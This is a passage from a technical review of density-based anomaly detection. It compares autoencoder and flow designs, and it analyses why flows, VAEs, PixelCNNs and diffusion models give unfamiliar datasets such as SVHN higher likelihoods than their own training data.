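The probabilistic autoencoder freezes its encoder and decoder before a flow learns the density of the codes. Other designs train the encoder, decoder and flow together, or define the density over something other than the code. Each choice changes which anomalies the score can miss. In the table below, "the surface" means the set of outputs the decoder can produce.

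| Design | Order of training | Resulting density | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step model | Encoder and decoder first, density model afterwards | Density of the code | Distance from the surface, unless added separately |
| Joint model | Encoder, decoder and density model together | Density of the code, sometimes with the reconstruction error | How far the encoder has shrunk the codes |
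| Injective flow | Together or in two phases | Density along the surface | Distance from the surface |
| Normalised autoencoder | Encoder and decoder together | Density over the whole input space | Regions that the sampling during training never reached |

### Manifold overfitting

*Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022) gives a general reason for compressing data before estimating a density. High-dimensional data often lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A model with a density over the full space can concentrate its probability in an ever thinner layer around this surface. As the layer thins, the density on the surface and the likelihood grow without limit, even if the model distributes probability incorrectly along the surface.

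The simplest example from Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues has data with only two values, −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. The model is a mixture of two bell curves, one at each value, with a shared width σ and a weight for each curve. With the correct weights and σ = 0.1, the average log-likelihood is 0.77. With weights of 0.8 for −1 and 0.2 for 1, and σ = 0.05, it is 0.88, even though these weights make the rarer value look more common. The wrong weights lower the average by 0.58, but halving the width raises it by log 2, or 0.69, and the width can be halved indefinitely. At any fixed width the correct weights still give the highest likelihood, so maximising likelihood doesn't have to produce the wrong weights, but a high likelihood doesn't show that the weights are right. A VAE that they fitted to these data gave the value 1 a probability of only 0.53.

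A detector based on the wrong weights would assign −1 four times the density of 1, although 1 is more than twice as common. It would still flag an input of 0, which is far from both values. Manifold overfitting therefore does most harm when anomalies lie on or very near the surface of normal data and differ from normal inputs only in being rare.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues proved that this can happen on any smooth enough surface. For every smooth distribution on the surface, right or wrong, some sequence of full-dimensional densities approaches it while growing without limit at each point of the surface. The proof adds Gaussian noise to the distribution and then shrinks the noise. Unlike ordinary overfitting, this does not require memorising training examples. More data does not fix it, and testing on held-out data does not reveal it, because new normal inputs also lie on the surface and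 get very high likelihoods.

Images with added pixel noise have a full-dimensional density, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. But that density is still concentrated in a thin region, where its values are very high. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues measured the quality of generated images with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares them with real images and is lower for better samples. A VAE trained on MNIST scored 184 without extra Gaussian noise in the training data and 186 with it. A smaller VAE with a flow fitted to its codes scored 70.

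Compressing the data first removes the surplus dimensions. If the codes fill a K-dimensional space, a density over that space can't be arbitrarily high everywhere there are data, because it has to integrate to one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues proved that if the decoder reconstructs every normal input exactly from its code, then learning the distribution of the codes and decoding it gives the true distribution of the data. Latent diffusion models, which generate images by running a diffusion model on the codes of a VAE, follow the same two steps.

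The theorem assumes exact reconstruction, which no real autoencoder achieves, and it also depends on the code length. If the code is too short, the decoder can't cover the whole surface. If it is too long, the codes lie on a thin surface within the code space, and manifold overfitting can return. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues used codes of 20 numbers for all their image datasets, close to published estimates of how many independent directions such images vary in. Böhm and Seljak used much longer codes for FashionMNIST, of 40 and 64 numbers, so the theorem does little to explain their good results.

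Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues compared OOD detection using a flow on pixels with detection using a flow on the codes of a Wasserstein autoencoder, which is trained to give its codes a chosen distribution. They measured the accuracy of a single likelihood threshold, where 50% is guessing and a lower figure means that the OOD images tend to have the higher likelihood. With FashionMNIST as the normal data and MNIST as the outliers, accuracy rose from 36% on pixels to 95% on codes. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the outliers, it rose from 19% to 46%, so compression removed most of the likelihood inversion but detection was still slightly worse than guessing. Fixing manifold overfitting is evidently not enough to make likelihood a good detector on these colour images.

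### Training everything together

A joint design trains the encoder, the decoder and the density model with one loss, usually the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the codes' negative log-density. This lets the encoder learn codes that are easy for the density model to fit, but it also lets the encoder raise the latent density by shrinking the codes. The probabilistic autoencoder prevents this shrinking by freezing its encoder.

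Suppose the encoder divides every code by 10 and the decoder multiplies it by 10 before decoding. The reconstructions stay the same, but the codes now occupy a region ten times narrower in each direction. With 64 numbers per code, the log-density of every code therefore rises by 64 × log 10, or about 147. The loss falls by a large amount although the model has learned nothing about the data, and training can repeat this step indefinitely.

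Shrinking all the codes uniformly would be harmless on its own, because it does not change the order of the scores. But the density term can come to outweigh the reconstruction error, and training may then make reconstructions worse in order to shrink the codes further. In the extreme case, every input gets nearly the same code, which has a very high density and is useless for detecting anomalies.

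The best-known joint design is the deep autoencoding Gaussian mixture model (DAGMM) of Zong, Song and colleagues (2018). It combines each input's code with measures of reconstruction error, such as the relative distance between input and reconstruction, in one short vector. A second network estimates the probability that the vector belongs to each component of a Gaussian mixture, and the model uses these probabilities as weights to compute each component's mean and covariance. The anomaly score is the negative log-density of the vector under the mixture. Because the vector includes the reconstruction error, the score accounts for it without a separately chosen weight.

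DAGMM's loss includes a penalty on small variances, which keeps the components from collapsing. For a single component and a one-dimensional vector with variance v, the average negative log-density contains the term ½ log v, which falls without limit as v approaches zero. The penalty is proportional to 1/v and grows faster than the logarithm falls. If its weight is 0.05, the sum ½ log v + 0.05/v is lowest at v = 0.1, so the variance stops shrinking there. But the penalty only fixes the scale of the codes, so an encoder can keep the variance at 0.1 and still discard the features that would reveal an anomaly.

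Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, tested DAGMM on MNIST by treating each digit in turn as the anomaly and the other nine as normal. Its mean AUROC was 0.423, compared with 0.677 for an ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction error. On CIFAR-10 they could not train it well enough to recognise pure noise reliably. They were testing DAGMM as a rival to their own method, using public code and their own network design, so these results are better evidence of how delicate its training is than of how well it can perform.

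*AE-FLOW* (2023) puts a normalising flow between the encoder and the decoder to find anomalies in medical images. The score combines the flow's likelihood with the difference between the scan and a reconstructed normal version of it, a comparison modelled on how radiologists diagnose. Because the flow is invertible, it discards none of the information in the encoder's features. However, the volume term in its likelihood accounts only for stretching inside the flow, so an encoder also trained on this likelihood could raise the density by shrinking the features before they reach the flow.

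Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues made the most direct comparison of joint and two-step training by training the same combination of VAE and flow both ways. On SVHN, the FID was 253 when they trained the parts together by maximum likelihood and 53 when they trained them in two steps. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 262 and 175. These results are strong evidence for two-step training in image generation, but weaker evidence for it in detection. In Böhm and Seljak's 2022 tests, the code-based part of a VAE's bound detected digits among clothing almost as well as their two-step model.

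### Densities along a surface

Shrinking the codes would bring no benefit if the density accounted for the decoder's stretching, as it does in injective flows. An injective flow is a map G that sends different codes of K numbers to different inputs of N numbers, with K smaller than N. Its outputs form a K-dimensional surface in the input space.

The Jacobian matrix J of this map has N rows and K columns, so it is not square and has no determinant. One can still work out how much G stretches volume. Take a tiny cube of codes with sides of length ε. The map turns it into a slanted box whose edges are the columns of J multiplied by ε. If Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped, the entries of JᵀJ are the dot products of the columns with each other, which contain all the lengths and angles of the box. The box has K-dimensional volume

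ε^K · √det(JᵀJ).

The cube and the box hold the same probability, so the density on the surface is the density of the code divided by the stretching factor:

log p(x) = log p(z) − ½ log det(JᵀJ).

The volume term has a minus sign because G maps codes to data, whereas the flow f in the earlier formula mapped data to the base distribution. If K equals N, the formula here becomes the ordinary change-of-variables formula.

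For example, G(z) = (3z, 4z) maps a number z to a point on a sloping line. The only column of J is (3, 4), so JᵀJ is 9 + 16 = 25 and the stretching factor is its square root, 5. One unit of code covers five units of line, so the log-density on the line is lower than the log-density of the code by log 5, or about 1.61.

When the encoder shrinks 64-number codes tenfold, the decoder must stretch them ten times more, so the volume term cancels the whole gain of 147. This term also accounts for uneven stretching, which the probabilistic autoencoder leaves out by dropping its Hessian term.

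Computing the term during training takes a lot of computation. Brehmer and Cranmer's M-flow (2020) avoids this by learning the surface first and fitting the density afterwards, while later "rectangular" flows compute the term with automatic differentiation and linear algebra. In *Out-of-distribution detection using normalizing flows on the data manifold* (2023), Razavi, Mehmanchi and colleagues object that M-flow may learn a surface that makes the density hard to fit. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues instead train in two steps and use the formula only afterwards, but they preferred latent density for their main OOD tests because the formula holds only if the encoder and decoder invert each other exactly on the data.

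Inputs off the surface are a bigger problem for anomaly detection. The density of an injective flow is probability per unit of length or area along the surface, and it is zero everywhere else. Real inputs contain noise, so nearly all of them, normal or not, lie slightly off the surface and have a log-density of minus infinity. The usual remedy is to encode the input and evaluate the density at its reconstruction. Like latent density alone, this misses anomalies that lie far from the surface but have common codes. To catch these, a score has to include the reconstruction error too, and the density formula does not determine how much weight to give it.

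Razavi and colleagues built a score of this kind from a single Glow model. They reconstructed each image from the model's first d outputs, setting the others to zero, and trained the model on its likelihood plus a penalty for reconstruction error. The likelihood still used all 3,072 outputs, so images off the surface kept a finite density.

The results depended heavily on the type of penalty. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and d = 10, squared error raised the AUROC against MNIST digits from 0.002 for plain Glow to 0.93, but a Huber penalty, which grows more slowly for large errors, raised it only to 0.008. The added reconstruction term can therefore greatly improve detection when the outliers look very different from the normal images, but it made little difference against the house numbers in SVHN. There, the AUROC stayed between 0.046 and 0.119 at every code length and with both penalties,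 compared with 0.057 for plain Glow.

### Reconstruction error as an energy

Yoon and colleagues took a different route with the normalised autoencoder, which turns the reconstruction error itself into a density. If l(x) is the reconstruction error of input x, the density is

p(x) = exp(−l(x)/T) / Ω,

where T is a constant called the temperature and Ω is the integral of exp(−l(x)/T) over all possible inputs. Models of this form are called energy-based, and here the energy is l(x). The density covers the whole input space, so it needs no separate term for inputs off the surface.

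An ordinary autoencoder may not give such a density, because the integral can be infinite. In the earlier PCA example, exp(−l/T) equals 1 along an infinite diagonal, so the integral is infinite. Requiring Ω to be finite excludes such cases.

The simplest case is an autoencoder that reconstructs a single number x as a · x, with error (1 − a)²x². Ordinary training gives a = 1, so the error is zero for every input, including anomalies. With T = 1, the normalised version defines a Gaussian with variance 1/(2(1 − a)²). If the data have mean 0 and variance 1, maximum likelihood gives a ≈ 0.29. The autoencoder now reconstructs even normal inputs imperfectly, but its error grows as inputs become more unusual, from 0.5 at x = 1 to 4.5 at x = 3.

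With a deep network, nobody can compute Ω directly, but training only needs its gradient. The gradient of the average negative log-likelihood is

(1/T) · [average of ∇l over the training data − average of ∇l over samples from the model],

where ∇l is the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to the network's weights. Each training step lowers the error on normal data and raises it on the model's own samples. The samples come mostly from regions where the error is low. If the autoencoder reconstructs some kind of outlier well, examples of it should turn up among the samples, and training then makes their reconstruction worse.

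The samples are hard to draw. Yoon and colleagues use Langevin sampling, which repeatedly moves an image towards higher density while adding a little noise. Short chains of these steps that start from training images never reach low-error regions far from the data. The normalised autoencoder instead runs a first chain among the codes, decodes the result and runs a second chain from there in image space. For MNIST, the first chain takes 10 steps and the second takes 50.

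In the test with held-out digits, nearly all of the normalised autoencoder's gain over an ordinary autoencoder depended on how the chains were started. Its mean AUROC was 0.955 when the starting points came from the chain among codes, but only 0.679 when they were training images, about the same as an ordinary autoencoder. The digit 1 had been especially difficult, because an autoencoder can reconstruct it from strokes learned from other digits. The AUROC for that digit rose from 0.131 to 0.919.

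The normalised autoencoder also does well on the pairs of datasets where other models fail. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the outliers, Yoon and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.920, compared with 0.175 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.260 for Glow. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) report 0.919 for the same pair and 0.995 for FashionMNIST against MNIST. With SVHN as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, they report 0.948 for the normalised autoencoder and 0.987 for the likelihood of an ordinary flow. A detector that performs well in both directions is useful because users rarely know in advance what the anomalies will look like.

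These results depend on tuning. Yoon and colleagues chose settings with a separate set of outliers, such as plain grey images for the MNIST tests, so tuning used some anomalies. In shorter experiments with the digit 9 held out, the AUROC rose from 0.552 without ordinary autoencoder training beforehand to 0.945 after 50 passes of it. The code length mattered less than usual. The ordinary autoencoder's best AUROC was 0.825, with a code of 8 numbers, and the normalised version beat that at every length tested from 16 to 128.

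Training is also slow. One pass through MNIST took 10 minutes on a Tesla V100 graphics processor, and one through CIFAR-10 took 500 seconds, so the usual 50 passes took about seven or eight hours. Once trained, the model scores inputs as fast as any other autoencoder. Log p(x) equals −l(x)/T minus a constant, so ranking inputs by density is the same as ranking them by reconstruction error, and each score requires running the network only once.

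It is less clear how literally to take the density. Exact Langevin sampling requires a fixed relation between the step size and the noise, but Yoon and colleagues abandoned that relation for images because other settings worked better. For MNIST they used a step size of 10 with noise of 0.05, whereas the exact relation would give a step size of 0.00125. The samples therefore don't follow the formula's distribution closely, and the trained model is only an approximate maximum-likelihood fit.

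The statistical meaning of the anomaly score matters in collider physics, where researchers search for unknown particles without assuming a particular theory of what they look like. In *Towards a Statistical Interpretation of the Normalized Autoencoder*, Das, Ostertag-Henning and colleagues (2026) argue that energy-based training ties the score to a learned likelihood. They also introduce a Bayesian version of the autoencoder that estimates its own uncertainty.

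Das and colleagues tested the method on a toy model and on jets, the narrow sprays of particles that collisions produce. The task was to separate top-quark jets from the much more common jets of ordinary quarks and gluons. They report competitive performance that is also symmetric, meaning that detection works whichever type the model learns as normal. An ordinary autoencoder trained on top-quark jets can often reconstruct the other jets as well, because their structure is simpler.

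### A pretrained autoencoder for time series

*VAN-AD* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a flow with a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. The autoencoder was trained on ordinary photographs and stays frozen, so only the flow is trained on the new data. This suits monitoring systems that have too little data to train a large network from scratch.

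The method turns a window of sensor readings into a greyscale image with one row per sensor and one column per time step, then enlarges it to 224 × 224 pixels. It hides half of the image's patches in a checkerboard pattern and has the autoencoder fill them in, then does the same with the other half. The two sets of filled-in patches form a complete reconstruction, which the method converts back into sensor readings.

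A network this capable reconstructs many anomalies well, so Chen and colleagues exaggerate the errors. They multiply each sensor's reconstruction by the standard deviation σ of its readings in the window and add the mean μ. Since they first standardise the data, a typical normal window has σ near 1 and μ near 0, and little changes. If the autoencoder reconstructs a window perfectly, this adjustment creates an average squared error of

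σ² · [(1 − σ)² + μ²].

A window with σ = 2 and μ = 0 gets an error of 4. But a sensor stuck at a constant value has σ = 0, so its error is zero however far the value is from normal. Chen and colleagues note that this part of the score can miss long, stable anomalies, and they use the flow to detect them.

The flow estimates the joint density of all the sensor readings at one time step, so its density is over data values, not codes. It is trained on reconstructions of normal data, which are smoother than the originals, but at test time it scores the original readings. It ignores the order of time steps, so it can't detect a normal set of readings that occurs at the wrong moment. The final score is the adjusted reconstruction error plus a weight times the flow's negative log-density. Weights between 0.01 and 0.1 worked well.

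Chen and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets with between 1 and 72 variables, including taxi trips, network traffic, water treatment, server measurements and readings from a Mars rover. Its mean AUROC was 0.853 with the flow and 0.764 without it, compared with 0.730 for the best of 14 other methods.

More than half of the flow's average gain comes from one dataset, PUMP, which contains sensor readings from water pumps. Adding the flow raised the AUROC there from 0.466 to 0.937. However, the unmodified autoencoder had already scored 0.809 on PUMP, and the adjustment by σ and μ lowered this to 0.466. Adding the flow without the adjustment gave 0.935. Much of the apparent gain on PUMP therefore only reverses the drop caused by the adjustment. The flow raised the AUROC by about 0.10 to 0.13 on the space-weather, server and network-traffic data, and made almost no difference on the other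 five datasets.

It is also uncertain whether the density model has to be a flow. Chen and colleagues tried several alternatives and scored them with a version of the AUROC that tolerates small timing errors. On PUMP, a Gaussian mixture scored 0.798. The flow scored 0.921 when its base distribution was a normal distribution centred on a random point, but 0.794, no better than the mixture, when the centre was at zero, as is usual. A fully trained flow could compensate for any shift of the centre, so such a large difference suggests that the result depends on how training starts. Chen and colleagues trained for only five passes through the data.

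Chen and colleagues also tried training the autoencoder along with the flow. Updating all of the autoencoder's weights lowered the AUROC from 0.937 to 0.803 on PUMP, from 0.815 to 0.652 on the server data and from 0.829 to 0.744 on the space-weather data. They suspect that the autoencoder overfitted and lost some of what it had learned from photographs. Another cause could be that the autoencoder shrank its output, since the flow can more easily give a high density to a more uniform output. The learning rate of 0.005 was also high for adjusting a large pretrained network, and a lower rate might have reduced the AUROC less.

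## Which models give unfamiliar data higher likelihood than their training data?

Flows, VAEs, autoregressive models and diffusion models can all give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than their training images. Nalisnick and colleagues documented this in 2018 while testing Bishop's rule as a safeguard for classifiers. The rule failed on several standard pairs of image datasets.

### The 2018 measurements

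Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow model on FashionMNIST and another on CIFAR-10. Both were small enough to fit on a single graphics processor, but the CIFAR-10 model reached 3.46 bits per dimension, close to the full-size Glow's 3.35. They then used each model to score images from a dataset it had never seen. For comparison, they also trained models on MNIST and SVHN.

| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
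|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training set | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test set | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test set | 1.833 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training set | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test set | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test set | 2.389 |
| MNIST | MNIST, test set | 1.262 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test set | 2.057 |

Fewer bits per dimension mean higher likelihood. Under the CIFAR-10 model, the house numbers in SVHN score 1.075 bits per dimension lower than the CIFAR-10 test images. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Under the FashionMNIST model, digits score 1.125 bits per dimension lower than clothing, or 882 bits per image.

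Overfitting can't explain gaps of this size. The CIFAR-10 model scores its training images only 0.078 bits per dimension better than its test images, but it scores SVHN images almost a full bit per dimension better than the training images. The whole histogram of SVHN scores is shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few extreme images can't explain the gap either.

The last row of the table shows that, on SVHN images, the model trained on SVHN does better than the one trained on CIFAR-10, by 0.332 bits per dimension. Maximum-likelihood training should produce this result, since it selects the model that gives a particular dataset the highest likelihood. But anomaly detection requires a single model to rank two kinds of input in the right order, which the training objective doesn't guarantee.

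Nalisnick and colleagues found the same inversion when they trained on CelebA and tested on SVHN. A Glow model trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave much higher likelihoods to SVHN and slightly higher ones to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes). RealNVP behaved like Glow. Choi and colleagues independently reported the inversion between CIFAR-10 and SVHN for Glow in the same year.

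### Ruling out simple causes

The flow architecture was one possible cause, so Nalisnick and colleagues repeated the two main comparisons with a PixelCNN and a VAE. Both gave the unfamiliar images higher likelihoods. A VAE gives only a bound on the likelihood, which might have distorted the ranking, but a PixelCNN computes the likelihood exactly.

Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) report in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* that a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 scored 3.12 bits per dimension on its own test set and 2.13 on SVHN, a gap nearly as large as Glow's. Another, trained on FashionMNIST, scored 2.78 on clothing, 1.50 on MNIST and 2.48 on KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters. These models assign probabilities to whole-number pixel values instead of densities to continuous ones, so the difference between density and probability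 is not enough to explain likelihood inversion.

The volume term was another possible cause. When Nalisnick and colleagues split Glow's log-likelihood into its two parts, the base term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, but the volume term was clearly higher and outweighed that difference. They then built a constant-volume Glow, whose coupling layers only shift values. It still gave SVHN higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 training images. The volume term in such a flow is the same for every image, so the base term must have been higher for SVHN this time.

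Nalisnick and colleagues measured the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images while Glow trained on CIFAR-10. SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout, so stopping the training early would not have helped.

They also trained five Glow models from different random starting points and averaged their likelihoods, because ensembles of classifiers are less prone to overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. The gap hardly changed, as expected. An average of five densities is always at least one fifth of the largest, so an ensemble's log-likelihood for an image can be at most 2.3 bits below the highest of the five, far less than the 3,300-bit gap. The experiment rules out simple averaging as a remedy, but it leaves open whether disagreement between the models could reveal unfamiliar inputs.

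The most extreme scores came from artificial images. Under the CIFAR-10 model, a plain grey image scored 0.589 bits per dimension, a far higher likelihood than any of the real datasets received, while random noise scored 15.773. Under the FashionMNIST model, an all-black image scored 0.339 and noise 8.686. A model that treats all pixel levels as equally likely would score 8, so both models give noise a lower likelihood than uniform guessing would. A detector that flags only low likelihoods would therefore catch some unfamiliar inputs, such as noise, but would accept a blank image from a broken camera as extremely normal.

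### The inversion runs in one direction

Swapping the training and test datasets removes the problem. A Glow model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods than SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST lower likelihoods than MNIST. Nalisnick and colleagues link this to the smaller variance of SVHN's pixel values.

Kamkari and colleagues tested the asymmetry on many more pairs, using both flows and diffusion models. They trained one model of each type on each of nine datasets, four greyscale and five colour, and tested every ordered pair within each group. They chose neural spline flows over Glow because their Glow models generated images with visible artefacts. The table shows the AUROC of the likelihood for some of the 32 ordered pairs.

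| Normal data | Unfamiliar data | Flow | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.146 | 0.087 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.240 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.952 |
| Omniglot | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.360 |
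| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.921 | 0.877 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.528 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.490 | 0.470 |

Across the 32 ordered pairs, the AUROC was below 0.5 in 13 cases for flows and 11 for diffusion models. No two datasets gave an AUROC below 0.5 in both directions. Every model trained on one of the other four colour datasets tended to give SVHN higher likelihood than its training dataset, while the models trained on SVHN detected all four almost perfectly.

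Likelihood looks like an excellent anomaly score when SVHN is the normal data, but it is far worse than guessing when SVHN is the anomalous data. Someone who tests a detector in only one direction can therefore reach either conclusion, depending on which dataset they treat as normal.

The type of model also matters. With FashionMNIST as the normal data and Omniglot as the unfamiliar data, the flow failed badly, scoring 0.085, while the diffusion model did well, scoring 0.952. The diffusion models used grey images enlarged from 28 × 28 to 32 × 32 pixels, but this small change in the data seems unlikely to explain such a large difference in scores.

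Results for CelebA are less settled. Kamkari and colleagues found a mild inversion when the training data was CIFAR-10, but the PixelCNN of Zhang and colleagues gave the faces a lower average likelihood, at 3.33 bits per dimension against 3.12 for CIFAR-10. Kamkari and colleagues used closely cropped faces, whereas Zhang and colleagues shrank the original pictures. The name of a dataset is therefore not always enough to predict whether an inversion will occur.

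Diffusion likelihoods come from a numerical approximation, so Kamkari and colleagues checked whether approximation errors could cause the inversion. They normally followed the model's continuous-time flow in 25 steps and used 25 random samples to estimate the volume change at each step. Using more steps and more samples made the likelihoods more accurate but didn't change which dataset scored higher. The AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST got worse with more steps.

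### Images that the model generated itself

A model trained on CIFAR-10 gives high likelihoods to images of house numbers but never generates them. Kamkari and colleagues compared the likelihoods of unfamiliar images with those of images the model had generated. Generated images are the most normal inputs a model can have, since they come from the distribution it has learned.

The flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than its own samples in almost every case, with an AUROC of 0.014. The diffusion model's AUROC was 0.000. Both AUROCs were higher when real CIFAR-10 images were the normal data, so the inversion was worse with generated images. This is evidence that a poor fit to CIFAR-10 does not fully explain the inversion, because a model cannot fit its own samples badly.

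The inversion appeared even where likelihood normally works. The flow trained on MNIST separated real digits from clothing perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but when its own generated digits replaced the real ones, the AUROC fell to 0.007. The flow therefore gave real digits the highest likelihoods, clothing lower ones, and its own digits the lowest. A threshold calibrated on generated images instead of real ones would be far too low here, and the detector would accept nearly all the clothing.

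This happened with the flows for every pair of greyscale datasets, but not for every pair of colour datasets. The flow trained on SVHN still separated its own samples from CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.970.

The evidence for diffusion models on greyscale images is weaker because the paper reports conflicting results. The AUROC for generated MNIST digits against FashionMNIST is 0.000 in one comparison and 0.843 in another that used only 512 images. The small sample size cannot explain such a large difference. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, both comparisons give 0.000.

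### Similar rankings from very different networks

Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, extended the comparison to networks that do not normally provide a likelihood. They looked at how several networks rank the test images within CIFAR-10, instead of comparing two datasets. Two of the networks, I-JEPA and DINOv2, learn to turn images into features. To get a density-like score from these two, they combined a simple reference density for the features with a measure of how much the network stretches volume near each image. The calculation resembles a flow's change of variables, but the result need not integrate to one.

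They compared the rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. The rankings from a diffusion model and PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, had a correlation of 0.89. The ranking from iGPT, a transformer that generates images piece by piece, had a correlation of 0.75 with each of them. I-JEPA's ranking was less similar, with correlations of 0.46 with the diffusion model's and 0.49 with iGPT's. In each of these rankings, visually simple images tended to come first.

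DINOv2 was the exception, as its correlations with the diffusion model, PixelCNN++ and iGPT were between −0.07 and −0.02. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because DINOv2 learned from much larger images than those in CIFAR-10. However, I-JEPA and the diffusion model also received enlarged CIFAR-10 images, so size may not be the whole reason.

The ranking also barely depended on the training images. Lu and colleagues retrained Glow on only the 10% of CIFAR-10 images that the original model had given the lowest likelihoods, and the new ranking had a correlation of 1.00 with the old one. They then trained Glow on the single image with the lowest likelihood, and the correlation was still between 0.84 and 0.89, depending on how long training had run. For iGPT, it was between 0.94 and 0.96. Because the ranking stays almost the same when nearly all the training data are removed, it can't mainly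 reflect how much an input differs from those data, which is what a detector should measure.

### Continuous flows and speech

A continuous normalising flow replaces a fixed stack of layers with a network that assigns a velocity to every point at every moment. Following these velocities gradually turns noise into data, and following them backwards turns an input into noise. As in other flows, the log-likelihood is the sum of a base term and a volume term.

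Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) found in *The Signal in the Noise* that continuous flows turn unfamiliar images into noise that is highly unusual for the base distribution. The likelihood doesn't reflect this, so the standard score can fail to distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones even when the flow has separated them.

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, looked for the same problem in speech. They used recordings of 78 American schoolchildren aged 6 to 11, treating correctly pronounced sounds as normal data and mispronounced ones as the anomalies to detect. Their density model was F5-TTS, a publicly available text-to-speech system trained on roughly 100,000 hours of speech.

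A mispronounced vowel is only a small part of a recording, so its effect on the overall likelihood could easily go unnoticed. Cao and colleagues therefore used a speech recogniser to divide each recording into individual sounds. They ran the flow backwards on the full recording but counted only the flow's changes in volume for the sound being assessed. The rest of the recording provided context, such as the child's voice and the background noise.

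The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.641, or 0.668 when Cao and colleagues used a ratio of likelihoods under two conditions. A measure of how straight the flow's path was reached 0.738, and a detector based on speech recognition reached 0.915. Cao and colleagues present their findings as evidence that continuous flows share the likelihood problem seen in images. But an AUROC of 0.641 means that the likelihood detected unfamiliar data weakly, whereas the AUROC would be below 0.5 if unfamiliar data usually received a higher likelihood than familiar data.

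The only evidence for inversion is a single example, the vowel in "cat", where a mispronounced version got a higher likelihood than a correct one. With an AUROC of 0.641, about 36% of such pairs would be in the wrong order anyway, so this one pair is weak evidence. The study shows that likelihood was a poor score for this task, but not that speech models systematically assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar sounds, in the way that CIFAR-10 models do to images of house numbers.

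### When does a low AUROC count as a failure?

An AUROC clearly below 0.5 indicates a likelihood inversion, but a value near 0.5 is harder to interpret. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both consist of small photographs of everyday things, so the AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53 between them may just mean that the images are too similar for their likelihoods to differ much.

Chance also affects the AUROC. If a score carries no information, the AUROC typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.04 with 100 images in each group, and by about 0.004 with 10,000. A value of 0.47 could therefore be due to chance with 100 images per group, but with 10,000 it points to a real but slight inversion.

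An AUROC near 0.5 can also hide a severe failure. Suppose the anomalies for the CIFAR-10 Glow model were half plain grey images and half random noise. The grey images would get higher likelihoods than almost every photograph and the noise would get lower ones, so the AUROC would be about 0.5. The detector would catch all the noise but none of the grey images, though a person could easily spot both. A histogram of the likelihoods would show the two groups on opposite sides of the photographs.

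Kim and colleagues argue that the AUROC of a density model should be judged against what other detectors achieve on the same data. If every detector does badly, the task is probably hard, and the likelihood is not especially at fault. Let A₀ be the AUROC of the density model and A₁ to A_k those of k other detectors. They count a failure only if both of these conditions hold:

- The share of detectors with Aᵢ > A₀ is greater than a threshold β.
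- Among those better detectors, the smallest gap Aᵢ − A₀ is greater than a threshold γ.

In their tests on tabular data, Kim and colleagues tried values of β from 8/13 upwards and γ from 0.3 to 0.6. CIFAR-10 against SVHN clearly meets both conditions, since Glow's AUROC is 0.064 and other detectors exceed 0.9.

The "yeast" dataset shows how this definition differs from inversion. The flow's AUROC there was below 0.5, so anomalies tended to get higher likelihood than normal data. But only 7 of the 13 other detectors did better, one of them by just 0.0002, and most of the 13 were also below 0.5. Kim and colleagues therefore do not count this as a failure of likelihood. Conversely, if a flow scored 0.65 and every other detector scored 0.97, the result would count as a failure under the definition with γ = 0.3, even though there was no inversion.

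The comparison with other detectors is useful, but the second condition depends on the smallest gap, so a single detector's score can change the verdict. Suppose a flow scores 0.10, twelve detectors score 0.95 and a thirteenth scores 0.12. The smallest gap is 0.02, so the flow does not count as failing. If the thirteenth detector scored 0.09 instead, it would no longer beat the flow, the smallest gap would be 0.85, and the same flow would fail for most choices of β. Using the median gap would avoid this problem.

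The high values of γ also make the definition strict. No flow with an AUROC of 0.7 or more can fail it, even if every other detector is perfect. The speech model doesn't fail it either, because its likelihood ratio scored 0.668 and the next best measure scored 0.701, only 0.033 higher. For a user choosing a detector for children's speech, the gap of almost 0.25 to the best detector matters more.

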